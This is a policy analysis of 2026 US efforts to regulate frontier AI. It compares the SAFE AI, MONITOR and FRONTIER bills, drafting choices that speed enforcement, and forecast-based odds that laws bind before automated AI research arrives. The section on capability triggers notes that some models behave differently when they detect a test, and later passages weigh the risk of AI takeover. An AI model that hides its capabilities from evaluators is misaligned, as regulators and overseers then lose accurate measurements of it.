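The executive branch acted quickly in 2026 where it relied on old statutes, but that reliance also made its actions legally weaker. Congress did not write the export-control law to shut down chatbots, and Schiff and four other senators asked which legal authorities the administration intended to use, who decides, and how a company can appeal. They also warned that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may turn to Chinese ones. Companies can sue over a restriction, but a suit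 takes months and the June restrictions lasted 18 days, so an emergency power can be effective before a judge has considered whether it is lawful.

### Congress and the frontier AI bills

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that eleven had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor. One of the eleven would have required developers to report incidents and accept outside audits.

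Pressure for a vote was unusually broad. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, urged congressional leaders to schedule a vote on their bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits. Even the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for the industry to slow down. Yet *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators in both parties expected no legislation to advance. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," the Democratic senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press.

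It is too early to conclude that the incidents of 2026 have failed to produce a law. The 1938 drug law passed 254 days after the crisis that prompted it, and Dodd-Frank passed after 674 days. Counting from the July break-in at another company, Congress would match the first by acting in March or April 2027 and the second by acting in May or June 2028. The harm so far is also smaller than in most of the crises that led to laws. Nobody died in the July incident, and the June shutdown ended before most voters would have noticed it.

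By early December the proposals had become stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
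| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will control Congress from January, but a law would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. It would also normally need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate.

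Any of these bills would have to start again in the new Congress, but lawmakers could reuse the text, as they did with Kefauver's bill in 1962. The MONITOR Act would turn much of the administration's current practice into law, replacing private negotiations with public rules. If a worse incident brings a vote within weeks, members will probably choose one of these drafts with little time to compare them, though they differ greatly. The SAFE AI Act could restrain fully automated AI research, while the FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would give it no binding standards to hold the developer to beforehand.

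## Can a law be written to take effect sooner?

A law can be written to take effect sooner, but mostly if the duties it imposes are simple. A statute can bind companies within weeks of signature if it states the duty in full and leaves enforcement to an existing agency. Standards, compulsory tests and licences take longer, because officials must write the rules and hire people to apply them. The draft SAFE AI Act of December 2026, for example, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

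Drafting does little to speed up a law's initial enactment, which depends on votes, but it can shorten the grace period, rulemaking and capacity building that follow. A shortcut helps only if it shortens the longest of these three stages.

| Drafting choice | Stage it removes or shortens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duty stated in full in the statute | Rulemaking | Congress must get the details right first time |
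| Emergency power from day one | Grace period and rulemaking | Wide discretion for officials, little warning for companies |
| Interim standards | Rulemaking | Poor standards may become permanent |
| Use of an existing agency | Building capacity | New work competes with the agency's old mission |
| Deadline with a default | Rulemaking | Rushed rules, or a default that nobody wants |
| Duty triggered by a measured capability | A second enactment | Needs tests that developers cannot game |
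| Delegated power to update definitions | A second enactment | Officials may not use the power, or may use it to weaken the law |

### Duties that need no further rules

The Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, shows how quickly a simple duty can take effect. Publishing such images became a crime on 19 May 2025, the day President Trump signed the act. Online platforms had one year to set up a system for removing the images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces that requirement and did not have to write rules first. The requirement took effect 23 months after the first bill was introduced in June 2024, and 12 of those months were a grace period.

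A fixed deadline, such as 48 hours to take down an image, needs no interpretation, but it also leaves no room for adjustment. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would take down lawful images to be safe. An equally clear rule could require AI developers to report a serious incident within a fixed number of days. A duty to "test the model adequately" would need interpretation, because developers and officials would disagree about what it required.

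A law can take effect quickly and still leave questions open. California's SB 53 took effect three months after it was signed, and ten months later *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined the choices the state still faced in carrying it out.

### Emergency powers

An emergency power can take effect immediately because the official who holds it decides each case as it arises. The SAFE draft's sponsors describe the emergency power in their bill as authority to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The secretary would not need a finished safety standard to use it.

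But the secretary would need to know that a model was dangerous. Under the draft, that knowledge would come mainly from a team of government evaluators inside each company. If the evaluators are among the measures that wait 18 months, the secretary would have to rely until then on voluntary tests, incident reports to the states and leaks. Starting the reporting duty on the same day as the emergency power would fix much of this with little downside.

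A halting order also works only if the company can halt the model. Anthropic did so within hours in June, but a developer whose model runs on many customers' computers might not be able to. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026)).

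The drawback is arbitrary power, since companies cannot tell in advance what will trigger an order. The administration's testing framework has a similar defect. Conner, writing in October, could not establish which models it covered or who had access to it (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). Congress could limit arbitrary use by requiring written reasons for each order and making it expire after, say, 30 days unless a court extends it.

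### Interim standards and existing agencies

Congress can also let an agency adopt existing standards. The 1970 act that created OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, gave it two years to adopt industry and federal standards without notice and comment. In May 1971, a month after the act took effect, OSHA adopted thousands of provisions, including exposure limits for about 400 substances. Writing them one by one would have taken decades at OSHA's later pace.

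Many of the borrowed standards were bad, and in 1978 OSHA withdrew more than 900 provisions, many of them trivial. In 1989 it tried to update hundreds of the exposure limits in a single rule, but a court struck the rule down in 1992, and most of the 1971 limits are still in force. Congress had allowed OSHA to skip the usual procedure when adopting the standards but not when correcting them. An AI statute could let the regulator adopt the EU's code of practice or the developers' own frameworks as a stopgap, but it should set an expiry date for them.

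Using an existing agency saves time on hiring, pay rules and computer systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would put a compulsory testing programme inside the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department has secure laboratories and staff with clearances, which an AI regulator needs early. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent framework to Congress, according to the text on congress.wiki. But testing would come before regulation, and Congress would have to pass a second law to create the framework.

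### Do deadlines speed agencies up?

In some fields, agencies miss most of the deadlines that Congress sets. In 1985 the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute reported that the EPA had met about 14% of the deadlines in environmental statutes. Agencies implementing Dodd-Frank missed most of their early deadlines.

Deadlines still seem to help, since OSHA and other agencies have tended to finish rules sooner when they had one. Part of the difference may be because Congress tends to set deadlines for the rules it cares about most, which agencies might have hurried anyway.

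An ordinary deadline is weak because nothing happens automatically when an agency misses it. Somebody has to sue, and the judge then usually sets a new date. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to write a rule by April 2011 on oil and mining companies' payments to governments. The SEC adopted one in August 2012, after Oxfam sued over the delay. A court threw that rule out in 2013, Congress cancelled its replacement in 2017, and the SEC adopted a third version in December 2020.

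Congress got better results when it set a default that would apply if an agency missed its deadline. A 1976 law on hazardous waste gave the EPA 18 months to write its main rules, and the agency took about three and a half years. In 1984 Congress set a series of deadlines for rules on treating waste before burial. If the EPA missed the last deadline for a type of waste, companies could no longer bury that waste at all. The EPA issued the first rule in November 1986 and the last in May 1990, both just before the ban would have taken effect.

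The EPA did much better the second time it wrote rules in this field, probably because the ban changed who gained from delay. Without a rule, chemical companies would have had nowhere to put their waste, so they wanted the agency to finish. But the rules were rushed, and a court struck down part of the last one in 1992.

A law can also put an agency's own draft rules into force by default if the agency misses its deadline. Under the 1990 law behind American nutrition labels, the FDA's proposed rules would count as final if the agency missed a deadline in November 1992. The FDA published the finished rules two months late, in January 1993, a short delay by its standards.

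An AI statute would need a default that companies dislike more than the rule. If developers could follow their own frameworks until the agency finished the rule, they would have little reason to want it finished. A ban on new releases in the meantime would give them a strong reason, but a slow or hostile agency could then block every new release by doing nothing. A milder default would let a developer release a model before the rule was ready if an outside evaluator had tested it.

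### Triggers and updates

A capability trigger lets Congress enact a requirement years before it applies to anyone. A statute could, for instance, require strict security once a model passes a named test of its ability to help make biological weapons. Legislators would have to decide in advance which evidence would justify the requirement, but they would not need to pass another law when that evidence appeared.

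Capabilities are hard to measure because a developer that runs its own test has a reason to stop just short of the threshold, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, recommends training compute as a first filter and capability evaluations as a complement. This order is practical because regulators can use compute to decide in advance which models to test, though a compute filter would miss smaller models that rely on heavy inference.

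Any threshold will need updating. LawAI suggests periodic reviews, a designated updater with enough information and expertise, and a clause stating the law's purpose. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows part of this advice by requiring a review of its thresholds at least every two years. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the first training run and later fine-tuning.

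But the official in charge could only raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models. Raising the thresholds would also be slow, because each change must go through notice and comment and then wait at least 180 days to take effect. Even with very fast drafting, a rule needs about nine months to reach publication, so a change would take about 15 months in total. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow about 7.5-fold in that time. The delay would mostly burden companies, since outdated thresholds would keep more of them under the law.

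The bill also leaves some of the updating to private verifiers. An organisation that wants a licence to assess developers must explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and it loses the licence if those methods become obsolete. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, supports this approach and says of fixed rules that "freezing them in place won't work", according to Capitol Releases. Using verifiers is faster than rulemaking, but the government still has to notice when a verifier's methods are out of date.

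### When the three bills would start

The SAFE draft's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the text on 2 December. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. States could set stricter rules.

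Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the bill's biggest problem, but 18 months is short compared with the time past rules have taken. Major rules outside the health department took 2.8 years on average, and at that pace a regulator would finish its safety standards 16 months late. Cutting the wait to six months without changing the procedure would mostly cause more missed deadlines.

Staggered start dates would help more. Reporting incidents and publishing safety frameworks could probably become federal duties within a month or two, because the largest developers already have to do both in California. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, already tests models by agreement, so compulsory testing might start after six months, if Congress paid for the staff. Only the hardest duties, the safety standards and the limits on how fast capabilities may grow, would need the full 18 months,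 and perhaps longer. These times are rough guesses.

The FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from discussion draft to introduction on 23 July (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Under the introduced bill, the main rules are due 180 days after enactment, and large developers must publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors within a year. The bill would also let a commerce official suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. On paper, the bill's main duties start six months before most of SAFE's.

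The 180-day deadline looks unrealistic, because every rule must go through the same nine-month procedure. The one-year date for frameworks is more realistic, since the bill lists nine things a framework must cover and developers could comply without the agency's rules. Assessments by licensed verifiers can't begin without those rules, because the agency must write the licensing rules and then examine applicants before any verifier can start work.

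The seven-week timeline also led to a small drafting mistake. The bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them elsewhere by letter, so the clause on updating thresholds points to "subsection (l)", which does not exist. The letters match the numbers in order, so a court would probably work out what Congress meant.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and her version no longer overrides stronger state laws. That matters for timing because a federal law that cancelled state duties on signature and replaced them a year later would leave a year with no duties in force. SAFE and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December, also preserve stronger state laws.

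The MONITOR Act would be harder to start, because it would require approval before release. If the requirement began before the verifiers were ready, no new model could be released, but if it waited for them, the law would have no effect until then. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, points out that such a requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Because there are about five frontier labs to cover, it thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. On that reasoning, SAFE needs one fewer thing built than the other two bills, because it uses government evaluators.

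### The case for waiting

All of this assumes that sooner is better, which the law scholars Dickinson and Frazier reject. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), they argue that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They write that good policy comes from experience, and that early laws cut short the period in which anyone can gain it.

Their main reason is that statutes tend to survive even when they work badly, because companies reorganise around them and some people come to make a living from them. Mistakes made in a big market can also spread. A Californian flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, which put potentially toxic flame retardants in homes across the country. Careful drafting does not reliably prevent such problems. The 1976 Copyright Act covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", yet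 courts still struggle to apply it to works made with AI.

They also object to duties that the government cannot check. If nobody in the agency can judge the audits, an audit requirement produces paperwork and may lead the public to think it has protection that it lacks. They compare such duties to the federal environmental impact statement, which can cost from $250,000 to $2 million and whose benefits nobody has properly measured.

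If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want three safeguards. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless Congress renews it. A sunrise clause delays the law until the agency can enforce it. A compulsory review then checks whether the law reduced the harm it targeted. They doubt that politicians will accept any of these, because restraint looks like neglecting the problem.

So Dickinson and Frazier prefer the common law that judges develop case by case, as Dickinson does in his own later article. Courts can apply defamation law to a chatbot's false statements and product liability law to a self-driving car. Each lawsuit brings out facts that no legislator could have predicted, and private claimants care less than officials about pleasing the president. Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts are sometimes slow, but they prefer a slow decision to a permanent mistake.

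### When waiting costs more

Whether to wait depends on how long waiting is safe. Suppose *T* is the time until a harm happens or becomes too costly to control, and *L* is the lead time. Legislators can then spend at most

*T* − *L*

learning before they begin. Take an invented case in which the harm is five years away and a law needs three. They have two years to learn. If the harm is two years away, the answer is minus one year, so the law is already late and each month of waiting makes it later. Dickinson and Frazier write that time "is not of the essence", which is true only when *T* is much longer than *L*.

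The same formula gives people who want to wait a reason to favour laws that take effect quickly. Cutting the lead time from three years to 18 months gives legislators another 18 months to gather evidence before they must decide.

The claim that rules are hard to change once adopted is also too general. Colorado, New York and the EU all weakened or postponed AI duties before they took effect, while companies pressed for lighter rules. OSHA's exposure limits and the 180-day email rule stayed in place for decades, but the workers and email users who wanted them changed had less influence than a large industry. An AI law that is too strict will probably be easier to correct than one that is too weak.

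Courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm, so in a catastrophe they have the same weakness as broad standards, and the developer may also be unable to pay for the damage. Senator Schiff gives social media as an earlier example of waiting too long, arguing that Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

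Dickinson and Frazier's argument about capacity is stronger, and a sunrise clause is a sensible way to address the problem. But an agency could postpone the law indefinitely by never declaring itself ready, so the clause needs a date by which the law takes effect regardless. The Commission's first version of the EU Digital Omnibus included such a date.

Some people who want Congress to act soon would still reject a bad bill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the FRONTIER Act's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill narrowed that provision, and Trahan's revision stopped overriding stronger state laws. Legislators learned to make these changes by arguing over a written bill, which they could not have done if they had waited to draft one.

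Some duties are also easier to repeal than others if they prove mistaken. Congress can repeal a pointless reporting duty without much resistance, since few people depend on it. A licensing system creates verifiers whose whole business depends on the licence, and they would lobby to keep it. That is a reason to begin with reports and tests, and to put an expiry date on anything that creates a new industry.

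## Is there time under short timelines, and what changes if they are longer?

According to a forecast published in August 2026, a bill introduced in January 2027 that takes three years to become enforceable has a 40% chance of binding companies before AI can do the work of a leading AI company's software engineers. If the bill takes eight years, the chance is 20%. In the same group's November view, even a law that took one year to become enforceable would probably come too late for AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. If transformative AI is ten or more years away, nearly any law has time to take effect, and the main danger is that it will be out of date when that AI arrives.

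### The calculation

A law binds in time if the milestone it is meant to precede has not arrived by the end of its lead time. Write F(*t*) for the probability that the milestone arrives by date *t*. A law introduced at date *s* with lead time *L* then binds in time with probability

1 − F(*s* + *L*)

January 2027 is a sensible date to start counting from, because a new Congress begins that month and every federal AI bill has to start again. The milestone used here is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's model gave it a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues report that Brendan Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. On his figures, a law that takes three years has a 40% chance of binding before the automated coder arrives, and one that takes eight years has a 20% chance. The model's own figures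 would give 30% and just over 10%.

A law started in January 2027 that took 79 months, as the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will, would bind in August 2033. A straight line between Halstead's estimates for January 2030 and January 2035 gives about a 74% chance that the automated coder will have arrived by then, so the law has about a 26% chance of binding first. A one-year law would bind in January 2028. A straight line between Halstead's estimates of 10% by January 2027 and 50% by January 2029 gives a 30% chance of arrival by then, so the one-year law has a 70% chance of binding first.

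Kokotajlo expects the automated coder sooner and Lifland later. The same method gives these chances of binding in time:

| Lead time | Law binds | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | January 2028 | 47% | 70% | 81% |
| 3 years | January 2030 | 14% | 40% | 50% |
| 79 months | August 2033 | Under 10% | 26% | Under 46% |
| 8 years | January 2035 | Under 10% | 20% | Under 45% |

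California's SB 53 took about one year, the EU's Digital Services Act about three, and the average OSHA standard nearly eight.

Lifland's figures for the two slowest laws are upper limits, and the true figures are probably nearer a third. The upper limits come from drawing a straight line between 2030 and 2070, the only dates available, but most of the probability over such a long period probably falls in its early years. The same method would have given Halstead's eight-year law 39%, almost double the actual figure.

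Kokotajlo and Halstead also gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive before January 2027. If it has not arrived by then, their estimates of the chance that a law is finished in time all rise by a ninth. For a law that takes three years, Halstead's estimate rises from 40% to 44%.

### What the November forecasts change

Lifland and colleagues now think these August figures are too generous. In November they came to expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, so a law that binds in January 2028 has less than an even chance of taking effect first. Under their forecast, a law that takes one year to bind has between a 35% and 65% chance of taking effect before AI matches top experts in nearly every field.

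Their methods give different dates. When they kept only the runs of their model that fit METR's findings, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Extending the trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff report from AI gave mid-2028. A law with a one-year lead time would arrive before only the mid-2028 date.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is a little less alarmed. He puts the chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. On these estimates, a law that takes one year has slightly better than even odds of being in time, while one that takes two years has poor odds.

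Tadepalli doubts the evidence behind the November dates. Anthropic may have given its researchers far more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration without any help from AI. The estimates from the staff surveys also look too high. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier AI, which implies that AI made them about 1.3 times faster. That figure is too low, as Tadepalli partly accepts, because OpenAI's question compared frontier AI with an older model rather than with no AI. If Tadepalli is right, the August table is a better guide than the November forecasts.

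### Which input matters most?

The table covers the automated coder, which may arrive well before AI transforms anything outside software. Suppose the milestone that matters comes a fixed time later. On Halstead's August forecast, the chances become:

| Lead time | Automated coder | 6 months later | 2 years later | 5 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 years | 40% | 45% | 70% | 100% |
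| 79 months | 26% | 28% | 34% | 58% |
| 8 years | 20% | 22% | 28% | 40% |

For a law that takes three years, using Lifland's forecast instead of Kokotajlo's raises the chance of being ready in time by 36 percentage points. On Halstead's figures, choosing a milestone two years later raises the chance by 30 points, and choosing one five years later raises it by 60. Cutting the lead time from eight years to one raises Halstead's figure by 50 points. So the choice of milestone matters about as much as the choice of forecaster, and the lead time matters more than either unless the milestones are far apart.

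The dispute over data bottlenecks therefore matters to legislators. If a bottleneck delays AI's wider economic effects until several years after AI research becomes superhuman, a law on unemployment or market power that takes three years to enact would probably be in time. The delay would not help a law meant to stop AI companies from automating their own research, because that automation would come first.

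Saving a year also helps more with quick laws than with slow ones. On Halstead's forecast, cutting a lead time from eight years to seven adds four points, while cutting it from two years to one adds 20. Legislators who have written a slow law gain little by speeding it up slightly. They would do better to take out the duties that need no further rules and pass those separately. Introducing a bill a year late has the same effect as lengthening its lead time by a year.

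Whether the bill passes matters more than any of these inputs. The formula assumes that it does, but most AI bills in Congress fail. If a serious bill with support from both parties has a one-in-four chance, which is a generous estimate, a three-year law has a 10% chance of passing and binding in time, and a one-year law has a 17.5% chance.

### When the lead time is uncertain

Nobody knows in advance how long a law will take, and this uncertainty can improve its chance of binding before the automated coder arrives. On Halstead's figures, that chance is 70% for a law that takes one year and 32% for one that takes five. A law equally likely to take one year or five therefore has a 51% chance, compared with 40% for a law certain to take three. The automated coder is more likely to arrive in any given month of the next two years than in any month of the 2030s, so finishing two years early raises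 the chance more than finishing two years late lowers it.

Laws rarely finish early. The AI Act's rules for stand-alone systems slipped by 16 months, and the duties in Colorado's AI law by 11. If a three-year law has a 50% chance of slipping by 16 months, its chance of taking effect in time falls from 40% to 37%. The drop is small because most of the danger comes before 2030 whether or not the law slips.

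Lead times probably also depend on AI progress, because fast progress makes alarming incidents more likely, and legislators may therefore move fastest when they have the least time. It would be unwise to count on this, because a crisis does little to speed up the stages after enactment, and companies automate their research where legislators can't see it.

### When the law changes the forecast

The forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so a law that slows AI development improves the odds that later laws take effect before the milestone. In the calculation, delaying the milestone by a year has the same effect as cutting a year from a law's lead time. On Halstead's figures, a one-year delay would raise the chance that a law with a three-year lead time takes effect in time from 40% to 50%.

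A law normally cannot slow anything until it binds, so a quick measure has to come first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list four options, from the simplest to the hardest to set up:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish.
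3. A cap on the AI that companies may use for their own AI research, for example only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, which independent assessors would judge.

They think the fourth option would be best if the government ran it well, but it needs the most preparation and an incompetent or malicious government could abuse it. They also believe the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little setup time. That estimate covers writing and enforcing the requirement, but not the votes in Congress.

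An administration could try to avoid the votes by using an old statute, as it did with export controls in June. Rasser (2026) uses the title *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* to call for a middle option, and the second and third options above are attempts at one.

Under the measure described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), AI companies would log how they use their computing power and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. They would then shift computing power from making AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers or safety research. In one illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19%. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year.

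That estimate is rough, and Larsen and Dean have little confidence in the details of their proposal. They also concede that "capabilities" work is hard to define precisely. A company could label much useful research as safety, and the auditor would have to decide whether it qualified. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. But the disclosures could start before any law requires them, and a later law would be quicker to write if auditors had already tested the method.

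A law can also bring the milestone closer, because some companies may hurry to train their next models before an expected limit takes effect. A long grace period, usually meant to help companies, would make this worse.

### Arrival takes time

The calculation treats each milestone as a single date, and a law as either in time or too late. In practice, AI will probably take over AI research gradually, one company and one task at a time. Mowshowitz separates several dates that people tend to confuse, including when a capability exists, when it changes the physical world, when humans drop out of AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He expects humans to lose that last ability more gradually than at a single moment.

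A law can take effect after the automated coder arrives but before human decisions stop mattering. If that period lasts two years, then on Halstead's figures a law that takes three years to bind has a 40% chance of binding before the period, a 30% chance during it, and a 30% chance after it. A duty to test new models would still be useful during the period, because companies would be releasing models all the time, but a limit on using AI for AI research would arrive after companies had reorganised their work around AI.

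Forecasters disagree about how long the middle period would last. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to allow for the time it takes to retrain AI with each improvement, which made the fastest transitions less likely. Lifland then shortened his own estimate, mainly because AI would also speed up the design and production of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), even a nimble and competent government would struggle to respond during a transition of only a year or two. If the transition is that short, nearly all the useful rules would have to be in force before it begins.

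### If transformative AI is ten or more years away

Under longer timelines, such as a decade, most of the delays described so far would no longer make rules arrive too late. A law introduced in January 2027 that took as long as the AI Act would apply with more than three years to spare. Two years in Congress followed by a rule at OSHA's average pace would take nine years and nine months, which would barely fit. A government could set up a new agency, let it hire and train inspectors, wait for technical standards and go through full notice and comment.

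Under longer timelines, legislators would also have time to pass a reporting duty first, use the reports to decide what to regulate, and revise the rules after a few years of enforcement. A decade has room for three successive laws with three-year lead times. The argument that lawmakers should wait for experience is strongest in this case, since waiting two years would use up only a small part of the time available.

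Writing rules early makes them more likely to become obsolete. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year. Together that is a 12- to 15-fold gain a year, or between 1,700 and 3,400 times over a three-year lead time, so any number that legislators wrote into a bill would be based on an earlier generation of AI by the time it applied. If timelines turn out to be long, it will probably be because this growth has slowed, so rules would become outdated more slowly. But they would also need to last longer. A rule written in 2027 for AI that arrives in 2040 needs to remain sensible for 13 years, and the AI Act's original categories were outdated within two.

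Longer timelines also expose a law to more political change. If transformative AI arrives in 2037, an American law passed in 2027 must first survive three presidential elections. A hostile administration can weaken an agency without repealing its statute, as happened recently at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the AI industry may by then be richer and better at lobbying. A law that was too weak in 2027 might therefore be harder to strengthen in 2033, even though legislators would know far more about AI.

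Under short timelines, the best law is narrow, relies on an existing agency and states its duties in full. Under longer timelines, it is worth building a permanent regulator that can update its own rules, and putting more effort into keeping it independent.

### Plan A, an attempt to make time

Most proposals take the arrival date as given and try to speed up the law, but *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes how the US and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this path Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the plan's aim as replacing a race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

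According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan depends on an agreement that both countries can verify. The two governments would first control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the large data centres that house them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of them. The new chips and those they found would go to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect, and monitoring technology would show what the chips were doing.

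From the early 2030s the two countries would let AI improve up to a limit that they raised together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more capable AI safe. Around 2040 they would hand some government functions, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AI they had come to trust.

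The plan would also work only for a limited time. Agreements between rivals break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after about two years. By the project's estimate, a government that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips might build something dangerous with them in a little over a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI may eventually need so little equipment that inspectors could not find it.

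Plan A also needs lead time. When it came out, the monitoring technology was one to two years away, which means July 2027 to July 2028. Halstead's August forecast gives an 80% chance that the automated coder will not have arrived by July 2027 and a 60% chance that it will not have arrived by July 2028. Both chances are much lower in the November forecasts. The two countries would also have to negotiate, and the history of arms control suggests that this could be slow. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons took just under two years from the first talks to entry into force, but it relied on inspection methods from earlier treaties.

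The scenario also assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, though the project tried to make China's choices realistic. In a 2025 guest article for the project, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh rated Plan A the least likely of four paths and a race between private companies among the most likely. The plan is therefore a weak forecast of what governments will do. It is still useful for the question of timing because it identifies work with a long lead time, such as the monitoring technology, that a government could begin now whatever it later decides about a treaty.

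### Who thinks there is still time?

People who expect transformative AI soonest often argue that ordinary legislation is too slow and that something quicker has to come first. Few of them conclude that all policy is too slow to matter.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can need several years to act, while AI might need only one or two more to match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Todd found that developments company leaders predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. If Amodei's estimate is off by the same proportion, AI would reach that level in one to six years, between mid-2027 and mid-2032. This correction is crude, but it leaves some chance that a law that takes three years would be in time.

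Amodei still supports legislation. He says that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly pursued laws that preserve options or prepare a quick reaction later, such as transparency duties, because nothing more seemed possible. He no longer thinks such laws are enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for federal legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily in the meantime. The proposals were received coldly outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Anthropic's competitors have an obvious reason to distrust rules that its chief executive proposes.

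Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), wants one as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. They disagree largely about how much time safety needs. If a year or two is enough, a domestic slowdown could provide it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than America's lead over China, so only an international agreement would provide enough time.

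Other writers think there is still time to act, though it is running out, and would use it to strengthen governments themselves. The Centre for Future Generations asks for deeper technical expertise across government, policy processes that can change quickly, and better forecasting. All three would be useful whenever transformative AI arrives. The think tank worries that the AI Act came too early and may lock Europe into the wrong approach, and it predicts that the act will be hard to amend. The quick passage of the Digital Omnibus suggests otherwise, though it mainly relaxed the act. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* is more hopeful about new institutions. It suggested in July that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.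 Such a body could avoid civil-service pay limits, but the companies it supervised would fund it.

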